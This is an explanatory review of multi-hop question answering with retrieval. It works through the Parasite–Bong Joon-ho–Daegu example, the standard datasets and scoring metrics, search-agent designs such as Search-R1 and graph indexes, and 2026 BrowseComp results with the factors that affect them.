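# Open problems in multi-hop reasoning over retrieved knowledge: why it is hard and how to test it

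## What is multi-hop question answering?

Multi-hop question answering is the task of answering questions that no single document can answer. A system has to find one fact, use it to search for the next, and combine the facts. Researchers took up the task in the late 2010s to test whether a program could read across documents. In *HOTPOTQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) argued that a system could answer most questions in the popular datasets of the time by matching them to a few sentences in one paragraph. Most systems tested today are large language models with a search tool. In *Retrieval–Reasoning Processes for Multi-hop Question Answering*, a survey of the field, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) call the task a core testbed for machine reasoning.

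A reader needs three facts to answer the question "In what year did the birthplace of the director of the Palme d'Or winner *Parasite* host the World Athletics Championships?" Bong Joon-ho directed the film, according to the festival's awards list (Festival de Cannes, 2019). He was born in Daegu, South Korea. The answer is 2011, because Daegu hosted the championships that year, according to the World Athletics calendar.

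A hop is one step in which a system finds a fact and uses it, either to answer or to form the next search. This question has three hops, from film to director, from director to birthplace, and from birthplace to year. The film's title is already in the question, and the Palme d'Or, the top prize at Cannes, only distinguishes this *Parasite* from other films of the same name, so it does not add a fourth hop. Bong Joon-ho and Daegu are bridge entities, which are people, places or things that link one hop to the next and are not named in the question. Yang and colleagues introduced the term with the question of when Radiohead's singer and songwriter was born, where the bridge entity is Thom Yorke.

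The number of hops a question needs depends on both the question and the documents a system can search, so the wording alone does not always show it. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) uses "Who is the maternal grandfather of Abraham Lincoln?" as an example of a two-hop question, because one can answer it by joining two recorded facts: Lincoln's mother was Nancy Hanks Lincoln, and her father was James Hanks. If an article named Lincoln's maternal grandfather, the same question would need only one hop.

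### Why one search is not enough

A retriever ranks documents for a query. Some retrievers rank documents by the words they share with the query. BM25, the standard method of this kind, gives rare words more weight. Dense retrievers use a neural network to turn the query and each document into a vector, a long list of numbers, and rank documents by how similar their vectors are to the query's. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means giving a language model retrieved documents to answer from. The simplest form runs one search, with the user's question as the query.

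On the *Parasite* question, that search tends to miss the pages about Daegu because the question contains neither "Bong Joon-ho" nor "Daegu". Its most distinctive words are the film's title, the prize and the name of the championships, so the best matches are pages about the film, its awards and the championships in general. The page on the 2011 championships matches hardly better than the pages on the other nineteen editions held up to 2025. A dense retriever does not do much better, since nothing in the question's meaning distinguishes Daegu from other host cities such as Helsinki or Osaka.

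A single search can still succeed by luck. Bong's page may well rank high because it mentions the film and the prize, and the search may also return a general page on the championships with a table of every host city. If it returns both pages, a careful reader can pick out the right row. If it returns only the table, the retrieved text contains the answer, but the model has no basis for choosing among the twenty rows.

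Yang and colleagues measured the effect on a large scale by running the same question-answering model under two conditions. In the "distractor" setting, the model received two paragraphs of gold evidence, meaning the passages that a dataset's makers marked as needed for the answer, and eight similar but unhelpful paragraphs. In the "full wiki" setting, a word-matching retriever chose ten paragraphs from more than five million, using only the question as its query. The share of exactly right answers fell from 43.4% to 19.8% on questions with a bridge entity, but only from 48.6% to 43.9% on questions that compare two things. Their explanation is that a comparison question usually contains both names, so one query can find both paragraphs. The model was small and predated the era of large language models, so its scores can't be used to estimate how well a current system would do. The contrast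 between the two kinds of question is still useful, because it comes from what the query contains.

### Chains, comparisons and intersections

The *Parasite* question is a chain, in which each hop needs the result of the one before. A system can't search for Bong's birthplace until it knows that he is the director. In a comparison, such as whether Albert Einstein or Abraham Lincoln was born first, a system can look up the two birth dates in either order or at the same time. An intersection asks for something that meets several conditions. One example, from Yang and colleagues' HotpotQA dataset, is "Which former member of the Pittsburgh Pirates was nicknamed 'The Cobra'?" A system can start from the list of players or from the nickname, and the answer is Dave Parker, the former Pirate who had that nickname.

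When Yang and colleagues sorted 100 of their questions by hand, 42 were simple chains of this kind, 27 were comparisons and 15 were intersections. Another six required finding a property of an entity through a bridge entity, such as a military unit's city through the air station where it is based. Two needed more than two supporting facts. The remaining eight were not usable multi-hop questions, because six needed only one paragraph and two had no answer.

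Many questions mix these shapes. To decide whether the director of *La La Land* or the director of *Tenet* was born first, a system must follow two short chains, each from a film to its director to a birth date, and then compare the dates. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) describes all such cases with a directed graph. Each node is a hop, and an arrow from one hop to another means that the second relies on the output of the first. The *Parasite* question is a straight line of three nodes. One of the paper's questions asks, in effect, when the restaurant chain behind the word "McDonaldization" first opened in the country where Horndean lies. It also has three hops, but the first two, identifying McDonald's and finding that Horndean is in England, do not depend on each other, and the third needs both answers.

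If each search yields one fact, the longest path through the graph determines how many searches must run in sequence. The *Parasite* question needs three searches in sequence. The McDonald's question needs only two rounds, because a system can run the first two searches in parallel. The film comparison requires four facts but also needs only two rounds.

### The search loop

A system that searches more than once runs some version of the following loop. Ji and colleagues compare systems by this procedure rather than by the model that carries it out.

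1. Start with a state that holds only the question.
2. Use the state to form a query for a missing fact.
3. Send the query to the retriever and take the top documents.
4. Read them and extract the fact, if they contain it.
5. Add the fact and its source to the state.
6. If the state settles the question, answer and stop. If the search budget has run out, answer or abstain. Otherwise return to step 2.

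To abstain is to decline to answer because the evidence does not suffice. Ideally, the loop handles the *Parasite* question like this:

| Round | Query | Page that holds the fact | Added to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | director of *Parasite*, Palme d'Or | the film | director: Bong Joon-ho |
| 2 | Bong Joon-ho birthplace | Bong Joon-ho | birthplace: Daegu |
| 3 | Daegu World Athletics Championships year | the 2011 championships | year: 2011 |

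The second and third queries each contain a name that the system did not have at the start. The number of rounds need not equal the number of hops. If the first search returns Bong's page, one round can supply both the director and the birthplace. A badly worded query can use up a round and return nothing useful.

In some systems, a fixed program decides when to search, and the language model only writes queries and reads results. A search agent is a language model that decides what to search for, what to read and when to answer. In either kind of system, a trajectory is the full record of one attempt: the reasoning, queries, results, documents read and final answer. Two systems can give the same answer to the *Parasite* question with very different trajectories, one using three searches and the other thirty.

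A language model can also draw on model memory, which is what it learned in training and can state without searching. Papers call this parametric knowledge. A large model of 2026 has probably seen all three facts about *Parasite*, Bong and Daegu many times in its training text. It could use "Daegu World Athletics Championships" as its first query, or answer "2011" without searching. That may be fine for a user who only wants the year, but it makes the question an unreliable test of whether the model can follow a chain through documents. Model memory also doesn't help when the facts are private or newer than the training data.

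### Three standard datasets

Much of the research on multi-hop questions relies on three datasets, all built on English Wikipedia or on other datasets that draw on it.

| Dataset | Questions | Hops | Evidence marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (2018) | 112,779 | 2 | supporting sentences |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (2020) | 192,606 | 2 or 4 | supporting sentences and fact triples |
| MuSiQue (2021, journal version 2022) | 24,814 | 2 to 4 | supporting paragraphs, sub-questions and their answers |

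For HotpotQA, Yang and colleagues showed paid crowd workers pairs of opening paragraphs from Wikipedia. Most pairs came from articles joined by a hyperlink, and the rest from lists of similar things, such as the highest mountains. The workers wrote a question that needed both paragraphs and marked the sentences that determined the answer. The resulting questions are varied and fairly natural, but the dataset doesn't record intermediate answers, such as "Thom Yorke" for a question whose final answer is his date of birth.

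Ho and colleagues built 2WikiMultiHopQA to fill that gap. They argue that marking sentences reduces the task to a yes-or-no decision about each sentence, which cannot test whether a system has reasoned from one to the next. Their dataset therefore adds triples of subject, property and object from Wikidata, a public database of structured facts. For Bong's birthplace, the triple would be (Bong Joon-ho, place of birth, Daegu). A program generated the questions by filling hand-written templates with such facts, which made a very large dataset possible but made the questions less varied. The dataset has 86,979 plain two-step chains and only 7,478 questions of the Lincoln's-grandfather type, which come from 28 logical rules about how relations combine. The four-hop questions compare the results of two chains, as with the two film directors.

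Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue from single-hop questions in five existing datasets, joining them wherever the answer to one question appeared in the text of another. They filtered the combinations to limit shortcuts, which are ways to reach the right answer without completing every required hop. Crowd workers then phrased each combination as one question. Because the questions were built this way, each comes with its sub-questions and their answers. If the *Parasite* question were in MuSiQue, the dataset would list "Who directed *Parasite*?", "Where was Bong Joon-ho born?" and "When did Daegu host the World Athletics Championships?", and a researcher could check a system's answer to each. About 68% of MuSiQue's questions have two hops, 24% have three, as this example does, and 8% have four. A second version of the dataset pairs each question with an unanswerable counterpart, whose paragraphs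 lack the answer to one of the sub-questions, so a system also has to recognise when to abstain.

All three datasets can supply paragraphs with each question, ten for HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA and twenty for MuSiQue, with the gold evidence mixed with distractors. A system that receives these paragraphs has a much easier task than one that must find the evidence in all of Wikipedia, so a score on MuSiQue, for example, is hard to interpret unless you know which task the system performed.

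### Scoring answers and evidence

Exact match (EM) is the share of answers identical to the reference answer after simple normalisation, which typically removes capital letters, punctuation and articles. If a system gives the reference answer to 60 questions out of 100:

EM = 60 / 100 = 60%

The measure is strict about wording. On the *Parasite* question "2011" scores one and "in 2011" scores zero.

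Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision (P) is the share of words in the system's answer that also occur in the reference, and recall (R) is the share of words in the reference that the system's answer contains. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R). For the answer "President Barack Obama" against the reference "Barack Obama", precision is 2/3 and recall is 1:

F1 = (2 × 2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8

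That score seems fair for a correct answer with an unnecessary title. But F1 measures word overlap, not correctness. The answer "in 2011" scores 0.67 on the *Parasite* question. If the question had asked for the closing date, the wrong answer "4 September 2010" would also score 0.67 against "4 September 2011".

Supporting-fact F1 applies the same formula to evidence. It compares the set of sentences that a system cites with the set that the dataset's makers marked. Suppose the gold evidence for the *Parasite* question is three sentences, one for each hop, and a system cites the first and the third but not the one about Bong's birthplace. Precision is 2/2 and recall is 2/3:

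Supporting-fact F1 = (2 × 1 × 2/3) / (1 + 2/3) = 0.8

The system has left out the only sentence that connects the film to the city, and it still scores 0.8.

Yang and colleagues also combined the two kinds of score. Their joint F1 multiplies answer precision by evidence precision, does the same for recall, and puts the two products into the usual F1 formula. Ho and colleagues extend the multiplication to their triples. Joint exact match requires both the answer and the set of supporting sentences to be exactly right. In the distractor setting, Yang and colleagues' 2018 model got 45.5% of test answers exactly right but only 12.0% on joint exact match. Part of that gap comes from how the evidence was marked, since human workers reached only 52.3% joint exact match on a sample of the same dataset. People agree less about which sentences count as support than about the answer. A system may also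 find Bong's birthplace on a page that nobody marked, and supporting-fact F1 would count that valid source as an error.

These measures are averages over a set of questions, whereas logical coherence is a property of a single trajectory. A trajectory is logically coherent if each step follows from the evidence and the earlier steps, and if the answer changes when the steps change. Each step must therefore be grounded, meaning that its claims are supported by evidence the system retrieved before taking it. Suppose the documents are edited to consistently give Bong's birthplace as Osaka, which hosted the championships in 2007. A system that reasons from its documents should now answer 2007. A system that still answers 2011 has not used the birthplace it read, yet both systems have the same accuracy on the original question.

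## How do step-by-step systems search and reason?

Step-by-step methods were developed partly because language models can fail to combine facts they recall separately, even when no search is involved. A model can often name a film's director and, asked separately, give that director's birthplace, yet get the answer wrong when a single question asks where the film's director was born. Press, Zhang and colleagues called this the compositionality gap in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022). They found it consistently in the GPT-3 models of the time, which they tested with two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts.

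### The compositionality gap

The gap is an error rate among questions whose separate hops a model can already answer:

gap = 1 − (hops and combined question right) / (hops right)

If a model gets both facts right for 80 questions but correctly answers only 60 of the questions that combine them, its gap is 1 − 60/80 = 25%. Dividing by 80 instead of the total number of questions separates failures to combine facts from failures caused by missing facts.

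Newer models have smaller gaps, but most still have one. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, gave models ten solved pairs, such as a book title and its author's birth year, and asked them to complete the next pair. Across four tasks, the gap fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, to 39% for the largest, with 405 billion. Most of that improvement came among the smaller models, and the 70-billion-parameter model did as well as the largest. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, did better. OpenAI's o4-mini had a gap of 18%, against 49% for GPT-4o, and DeepSeek's reasoning model had a gap of 31%, against 41% for its ordinary model. Two of the tasks were arithmetic and translation, so these figures don't measure chains of encyclopedic facts alone.

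Some models from late 2025 can make two hops without writing out intermediate steps. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt required immediate answers to questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions correctly, while GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly. Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. Gemini's prompt included a meaningless count from 1 to 300, and without it the model's two-hop score was 46%. Google provides no way to switch off the model's reasoning, so the test relied on a workaround that Greenblatt describes as "somewhat hacky".

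The ability to combine facts seems to arrive late in training. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of text, read three birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another. They then had to combine one of each to work out someone's birth year. The best models scored about 50%, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and most of that advantage vanished when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text. How a model learned its facts also matters. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, fine-tuned on invented facts, could not combine two of them, but could sometimes combine one with a fact from ordinary training. Fine-tuning a model on a company's private documents may therefore not be enough for it to combine the facts in them.

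Research on models' internals, summarised in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), offers a partial explanation. A model may retrieve the bridge entity correctly in its earlier layers, but its later layers often don't use it. Writing the entity down gets around this, and *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) describes written steps as a way to narrow the gap. Once "Bong Joon-ho" is part of the text, the model needs only one more hop to reach his birthplace. The written name can also go into a search query, so a method for improving poor recall became a way of searching as well.

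### Four ways to run the loop

Ji and colleagues distinguish four overall plans by when the system searches relative to when it reasons. The simplest, plain RAG, retrieves once and then reads, so nothing it reads can change what it searches for.

Interleaved systems alternate between reasoning and searching, so a name from one round can enter the next query. Four early examples differ mainly in what they send to the retriever. Suppose each has just established that Bong Joon-ho directed the film:

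| System | What sets off a search | Next query |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Ask (2022) | the model writes a follow-up question | Where was Bong Joon-ho born? |
| ReAct (2022) | the model writes a search command | Bong Joon-ho |
| IRCoT (2022) | the model finishes a sentence of reasoning | Bong Joon-ho directed *Parasite*. |
| FLARE (2023) | a draft sentence contains improbable words | Bong Joon-ho was born in |

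Press and colleagues proposed their own remedy for the gap, Self-Ask. Its prompt shows the model how to ask follow-up questions and answer each one before attempting the main question. ReAct prompts the model to write out its reasoning before each action. The actions include searching for a new page and looking up a word on the current one.

IRCoT, by Trivedi and colleagues, searches with the original question, has the model write one sentence of reasoning, uses that sentence as the next query, and repeats. FLARE has the model draft its next sentence before searching, for example "Bong Joon-ho was born in Seoul". If the model gave "Seoul" a low probability, FLARE removes the word, searches with the rest, and has the model write the sentence again. FLARE doesn't search when the model is confident in the whole sentence, which avoids unnecessary searches when the model is right but leaves confident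 mistakes unchecked.

A plan-then-execute system writes all its sub-questions first:

1. Who directed the Palme d'Or winner *Parasite*?
2. Where was ANSWER 1 born?
3. In what year did ANSWER 2 host the World Athletics Championships?

It then works through the list, filling in each blank before it searches. The blanks show which steps depend on which, so the system can run independent steps at the same time, as with the McDonald's question. But the model writes the plan before any documents are retrieved. If the second search returned only "South Korea", the third query would be useless, because the championships belong to cities.

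Newer systems therefore revise the plan as they go. *SEARCH-R* (Fu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewrites each sub-question, where necessary, using the answers found so far. *THOR* (Ling, Xu and Sun, 2026) gives every hop a slot with a required type, here a person, a city and a year. After each search, the system checks whether the evidence mentions the right entity, whether the answer has the right type, and whether the evidence supports the answer. "South Korea" would fail the type check for a city, so the system would rewrite that hop. If three retries fail, it can rewrite the whole plan. The procedure is an ordinary control loop, although Ling and colleagues present the design as a model of brain rhythms.

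The plan that needs the most computation explores many trajectories and keeps the best. Tree-of-Thoughts (2023) is the best-known method of this kind. On the *Parasite* question, a system might follow both Bong's film and the 1982 horror film of the same name, with one query for each director. It would drop the second branch if a scorer, usually another prompt or a trained model, gave it a low score because the 1982 film never won the Palme d'Or. If the system tries three options at each of the three hops, keeping every branch takes 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 steps. Keeping only the best two after each hop takes 3 + 6 + 6 = 15, and a single chain takes three. How much the search helps depends on the scorer, since a bad one can discard the right branch.

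### What the index changes

Each of these plans needs an index, the structure that stores documents for searching. Most systems use a flat list of passages, and the retriever ranks each passage on its own. A tree index such as RAPTOR groups similar passages, has a language model summarise each group, and then groups and summarises the summaries. If a summary of Bong's career mentions both *Parasite* and his birthplace, Daegu, one search covers two hops.

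A graph index links entities, passages or both. Software builds it in advance, often using a language model to extract the entities and relations from every passage. Microsoft's GraphRAG, whose name is now also used for the whole family of methods, divides the graph into communities of closely linked entities and summarizes each one. HippoRAG ranks passages with the Personalized PageRank algorithm, as *IndexRAG* (2026) explains in comparing the two.

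Personalized PageRank works like a random walk that starts from the entities in the question. At each step, the walk either jumps back to the start or follows a random link, and an entity's score is the share of time the walk spends there. Suppose the graph is a chain from *Parasite* to Bong to Daegu to the 2011 championships, with no other links. If the walk starts only from *Parasite* and has an even chance of jumping back at each step, the scores are 58%, 31%, 9% and 2%. They fall quickly with distance, and in a real graph Bong's links to other films and actors would dilute them further. The *Parasite* question is relatively easy because it also names the World Athletics Championships, so a second walk can reach Daegu from there.

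Many questions give no such help at the far end of the chain. *DeFT-RAG* (2026) reports that most graph methods retrieve the full chain of evidence for only 6–10% of three-hop MuSiQue questions, barely more than plain RAG. One method, LinearRAG, reached 28%, but it passed about 4,100 words to the model for each question, nearly five times as much as plain RAG. The paper attributes the low rates to a single search that starts from entities named in the question and rarely gets past the first bridge entity.

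An agent can search the graph again from each new entity, but how much this helps varies widely between indexes. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) compares the one-shot ranking built into three graph indexes with an agent that explores the same indexes through search and link-following tools. The agent raised scores by 22 to 30 points on LightRAG. On HippoRAG2, the change ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 14.5. On Microsoft's GraphRAG, it ranged from a loss of 6.7 points to a gain of 0.4.

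*Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (Fan, Xue and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence in favour of graphs. It tests the same language model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a flat dense index and five tree and graph indexes, and counts an answer as right if it contains the reference answer. With a single search, the model got 21.0% of MuSiQue questions right using the flat index and 48.0% using the best of the other five. The flat index held a full 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The 27-point difference measures the value of structure only if the other five indexes covered the same text, but building a graph of all of Wikipedia would be very expensive.

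Even when retrieval from a graph works well, the model still has to work out the answer from the text. *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* (Zarrinkia, Srinivasan and Thomo, 2026) studied a system called KET-RAG on the three standard datasets. The text it retrieved contained the right answer for 77% to 91% of questions, but the system answered only 35% to 78% correctly. Having the model rewrite each question as a series of incomplete triples, a small plan in the same format as the graph, raised accuracy by 2 to 14 points. For the *Parasite* question, the triples would be (*Parasite*, director, X), (X, place of birth, Y) and (Y, hosted championships in, Z).

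### Agents trained to search

Self-Ask, ReAct and their relatives rely on prompts, so the model's skill at searching is whatever it happened to pick up in general training. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained the skill directly, using Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The search call is part of the text that the model generates:

1. The model writes out its reasoning and, if it lacks a fact, a query between two special markers.
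2. The surrounding software detects the closing marker, pauses the model and sends the query to the retriever.
3. The software inserts the top three passages into the text, between another pair of markers.
4. The model carries on from the longer text. It either searches again or writes its answer between a third pair of markers.

The loop ends when the model answers or reaches a limit on the number of actions. If the model produces neither a query nor an answer, the software inserts a sentence telling it to think again. The model isn't told to ask about Bong before Daegu. It has to learn a useful order through reinforcement learning, a training method that makes higher-scoring outputs more likely. Here, an output's score depends only on whether its final answer exactly matches the reference answer. *ReSearch* (2025) describes a similar agent, also trained without worked examples of reasoning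 to imitate.

One detail of the training matters a great deal. A trajectory mixes text that the model wrote with text that the retriever supplied, and ordinary training would adjust the model on both. Jin and colleagues exclude the retrieved part with a mask. If ℓ is the training loss on a token (a word or piece of a word), and m is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for retrieved tokens, then:

loss = Σ(m × ℓ) / Σm

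Suppose a trajectory contains 150 tokens from the model and 1,350 from Wikipedia. Without the mask, nine-tenths of the terms in the loss would train the model to be more or less likely to write encyclopedia text, which is unrelated to how well it searches. Removing the mask lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average exact match on seven datasets, four of them multi-hop, from 43.1% to 34.3%, and its MuSiQue score from 19.6% to 10.8%.

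Jin and colleagues also ran plain RAG with the same retriever, documents and number of passages per search. It averaged 30.4%, compared with 38.5% or 43.1% for Search-R1, depending on which version of the 7-billion-parameter model they started from. Some of that gain comes from answering questions better in general, not from better searching, because training the instruction-tuned version without a search engine raised its average from 18.1% to 27.1%. Model size also mattered. The smaller base model scored 4.9% on MuSiQue after training, compared with 4.7% for plain RAG.

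### The systems side by side

Ji and colleagues compare systems on four axes: the overall plan, the index, the control that picks the next step, and the rule for stopping. Their table classifies eleven systems. The table below takes IRCoT, PAR-RAG, RAPTOR, GraphRAG and Stop-RAG from theirs and adds other systems whose procedures are clear enough to classify.

| System | Plan | Index | Next-step control | Stopping |
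|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | retrieve, then read | flat | rules | fixed budget |
| Self-Ask, ReAct, IRCoT | interleaved | flat | rules | fixed budget |
| FLARE | interleaved | flat | rules, triggered by low confidence | end of the answer |
| PAR-RAG | plan, then execute | flat or graph | verifier | fixed budget |
| Tree-of-Thoughts | many trajectories | none of its own | search over scored branches | fixed budget |
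| RAPTOR | retrieve, then read, or interleaved | summary tree | rules | fixed budget |
| HippoRAG | retrieve, then read | graph | rules | fixed budget |
| GraphRAG | interleaved | graph | rules or learned policy | fixed budget |
| Stop-RAG | interleaved or planned | flat | learned policy | learned |
| Search-R1 | interleaved | flat | learned policy | learned, within a budget |

The label "rules" includes prompts. In ReAct, for example, the model chooses what to search for, but a hand-written prompt makes it alternate between reasoning and searching. Search-R1 runs almost the same loop, and the main difference is that training has shaped its choices. Some of the classifications are debatable. Ji and colleagues class GraphRAG as interleaved, for instance, while Fan and colleagues say it normally retrieves once.

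The table has no column for scores because scores from different papers can't be ranked. For example, Search-o1, a prompted system that searches when its reasoning lacks a fact and condenses what it finds, scores 18.7% on HotpotQA in Jin and colleagues' paper, 33.8% in Fan and colleagues' and 45.2% in Ling and colleagues'. The first two papers used the same 7-billion-parameter model and the same 2018 copy of Wikipedia, but Jin and colleagues required an exact match, while Fan and colleagues accepted any answer that contained the reference answer. Papers also differ in the retriever, the prompt, the number of passages and the sample of test questions. Since one system's score can vary by 26 points between papers, a five-point lead over a system from another paper doesn't show which is better.

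Comparisons within one paper are safer, and they do not always favour more searching. Ji and colleagues find that interleaved systems tend to beat a single search in the papers that introduced them. But in Jin and colleagues' tests on the 7-billion-parameter model, plain RAG averaged 30.4%, IRCoT 23.9% and Search-o1 20.6%. In Fan and colleagues' tests on the flat index, Search-o1 beat a single search on HotpotQA (33.8% to 19.0%) but lost to it on MuSiQue (12.6% to 21.0%). A small model may do better with a single search if it handles repeated searching badly.

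### Hand-built pipelines or trained agents

Researchers disagree about whether people should design the search procedure or the model should learn it. Jin and colleagues argue for learning it through reinforcement learning, which needs only questions and answers. Prompting relies on a skill that the model may not have, and teaching by example needs many good trajectories, which are expensive to collect. In their comparison, both versions of the trained 7-billion-parameter agent beat IRCoT and Search-o1 by at least 14 points on average.

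Those two are fairly weak baselines, though. Fan and colleagues tested GraphSearch, a more elaborate pipeline that involves no training. It splits the question, searches for each part, drafts a chain of reasoning, checks whether the evidence is sufficient and searches again for whatever is missing. On the flat index, GraphSearch beat Search-R1 on HotpotQA (38.2% to 35.8%) and 2WikiMultiHopQA (47.4% to 33.6%) but scored about a point lower on MuSiQue. With the best structured index for each, GraphSearch scored 55.3% on MuSiQue, and an agent trained to search such indexes scored 40.8%.

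This supports careful design, but the trained agents were at a disadvantage. Fan and colleagues trained them on a random sample of 5,000 examples, whereas Jin and colleagues used the full training sets of Natural Questions, which is mostly single-hop, and HotpotQA, which alone has about 90,000 training questions. GraphSearch also uses separate prompts for splitting, drafting and checking, so it probably needs more computation per question. A fair comparison would give both approaches the same total budget for training and answering.

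Fu and colleagues' SEARCH-R combines the two approaches, which is often closer to what people build in practice. It follows a fixed plan-then-execute procedure but uses reinforcement learning to train the model that splits the question. With Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 43.6 F1 on MuSiQue, against 24.7 for Search-R1. It led by only 5.6 points on HotpotQA and 4.3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, probably in part because the splitting model had trained only on MuSiQue questions. The MuSiQue score dropped to 37.0 without reinforcement learning, and to 35.4 without the retrieval method, which favours passages where the question's entities are prominent.

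Ji and colleagues note that hand-written rules often need retuning for a new subject or retriever, and that learned policies may not carry over from the datasets and retrievers they were trained on. An agent's performance can also depend heavily on its harness, the software that runs the loop and offers the model its tools. *BM25 Wins at Scale* compared three harnesses using the same model, files and 150 questions. They scored 86.3, 82.3 and 43.9, while BM25, an old word-matching method, scored 82.1 without an agent.

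Most of these head-to-head comparisons use models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about whether a frontier model still needs a hand-built procedure. Fan and colleagues found a hint that the choice of index, at least, matters less as models grow. The average advantage of a graph index over a flat one was 14.7 points for trained agents with 3 billion parameters and 9.8 points for those with 7 billion.

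The two approaches also leave different records of their reasoning. A planned pipeline stores a separate sub-question and answer for every hop, so a reviewer can see that it took Bong's birthplace to be Daegu and which passage it relied on. Search-R1's trajectory may contain the same facts, but its training doesn't ensure this, because a trajectory that finds Daegu on Bong's page earns the same reward as one that guesses "2011" from the start.

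## How well do current systems score?

Leading models now answer about nine in ten questions correctly on BrowseComp, a widely reported test of web search agents. The 7-billion-parameter version of Search-R1, described above, got only 19.6% of MuSiQue questions exactly right. Differences between the models and between the tests both contribute to this gap. Their effects need to be separated because most detailed studies of why multi-hop search fails use models closer to Search-R1's size.

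### BrowseComp in 2026

OpenAI released BrowseComp in April 2025. LLM Reference's *BrowseComp*, a page that tracks published scores, describes it as 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find on the open web, with short answers that are easy to check. A made-up example is "Which film shares its title with a 1982 horror film, won the top prize at a European festival, and had a director born in a city that later hosted the World Athletics Championships?" Confirming that *Parasite* fits takes a few searches, but it's much harder to know where to start looking for the answer. A good test question would use a far more obscure film, since a large model could guess this one from memory.

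Scores have risen quickly. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 54.9%, in a comparison published in *SearchArt* (2026). These are some of the best recent results, with the highest one found for Google:

| Model | Reported | Score | Reported set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | October 2026 | 92.1% | up to 500 steps, compaction at 200,000 tokens |
| LongCat-2.5 (Meituan) | November 2026 | 91.9% | up to 1,024 rounds, history discarded at 256,000 tokens |
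| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | 91.5% | best score at any reasoning effort |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | July 2026 | 90.8% | up to 10 million tokens, compaction at 200,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | July 2026 | 90.4% | best score at any reasoning effort |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | February 2026 | 85.9% | search, browsing and Python |

The OpenAI scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which also lists Claude Opus 5 at 90.8%. The Moonshot and Meituan figures come from LLM Reference's tracker, and the Google figure comes from Steel.dev's. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*; *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the table is slightly out of date. Google's entry is even older.

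The top five are too close to rank. For a score of 91% on 1,266 questions, the standard error is:

√(0.91 × 0.09 / 1,266) ≈ 0.8 percentage points

A 95% interval therefore extends about 1.6 points in each direction, and only 1.7 points separate first place from fifth. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than this because every model was tested on the same questions, but the developers' set-ups also differ.

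Each developer in the table ran the test on its own model. When a second figure exists, it tends to be close but not identical. Claude Fable 5 scores 87.4% in OpenAI's table and 88.0% in a measurement by another developer, Thinking Machines, that Steel.dev cites. Trackers can also introduce errors. Steel.dev lists Claude Mythos Preview at 86.9%, while R&D World (2026) gives 87.9%.

A language model acts as the judge, deciding whether each answer matches the reference. *ArcticSwarm* (2026) notes that the benchmark's official judge is GPT-4.1, but Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.7. The choice of judge probably matters little when the answer is a name or a date, but changing the judge can move scores on long research reports by 10 to 25 points, according to a study cited in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. Leaked answers may also distort scores, although Anthropic reported that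 correcting three more suspect solutions lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score only from 83.97% to 83.73%.

### How the set-up changes the score

A BrowseComp score depends on the model's tools, token budget and surrounding software as well as the model itself. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 web search, a tool for opening pages, and code execution, and plotted its accuracy for budgets from 1 million to 10 million tokens per question. At the list price of $5 per million input tokens that Steel.dev gives, 10 million would cost $50, before any discount for cached text. Few ordinary users would spend that much on one question, though $50 is a ceiling and many questions presumably need far less.

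A budget of that size does not fit in Claude Opus 5's context window, which limits the text the model can process at once to 1 million tokens. Anthropic's system therefore used compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter summary so that the model can continue, at a threshold of 200,000 tokens. Each summary can leave out details that matter later, as OpenAI points out about long programming sessions.

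For the strongest models, the choice of context-management method seems to make little difference. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 91.2% with compaction at 300,000 tokens and 90.4% with a full million-token window and no context management, a difference within the margin of error. Qwen3.5-397B, an older open model, was much more sensitive to the method. It scored 78.6% when the software discarded the accumulated history and 69.0% when the software used a simpler method of condensing it. That 9.6-point difference is larger than the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the top score in the table.

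Developers can also run several copies of a model on one question. The following scores come from Anthropic, R&D World and Steel.dev:

| Model | One agent | Several agents | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, pre-release | 90.5% | 93.6% | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% | 92.2% | 1.8 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.7% | 86.6% | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% | 4.2 |
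| Kimi K2.5 | 74.9% | 78.4% | 3.5 |

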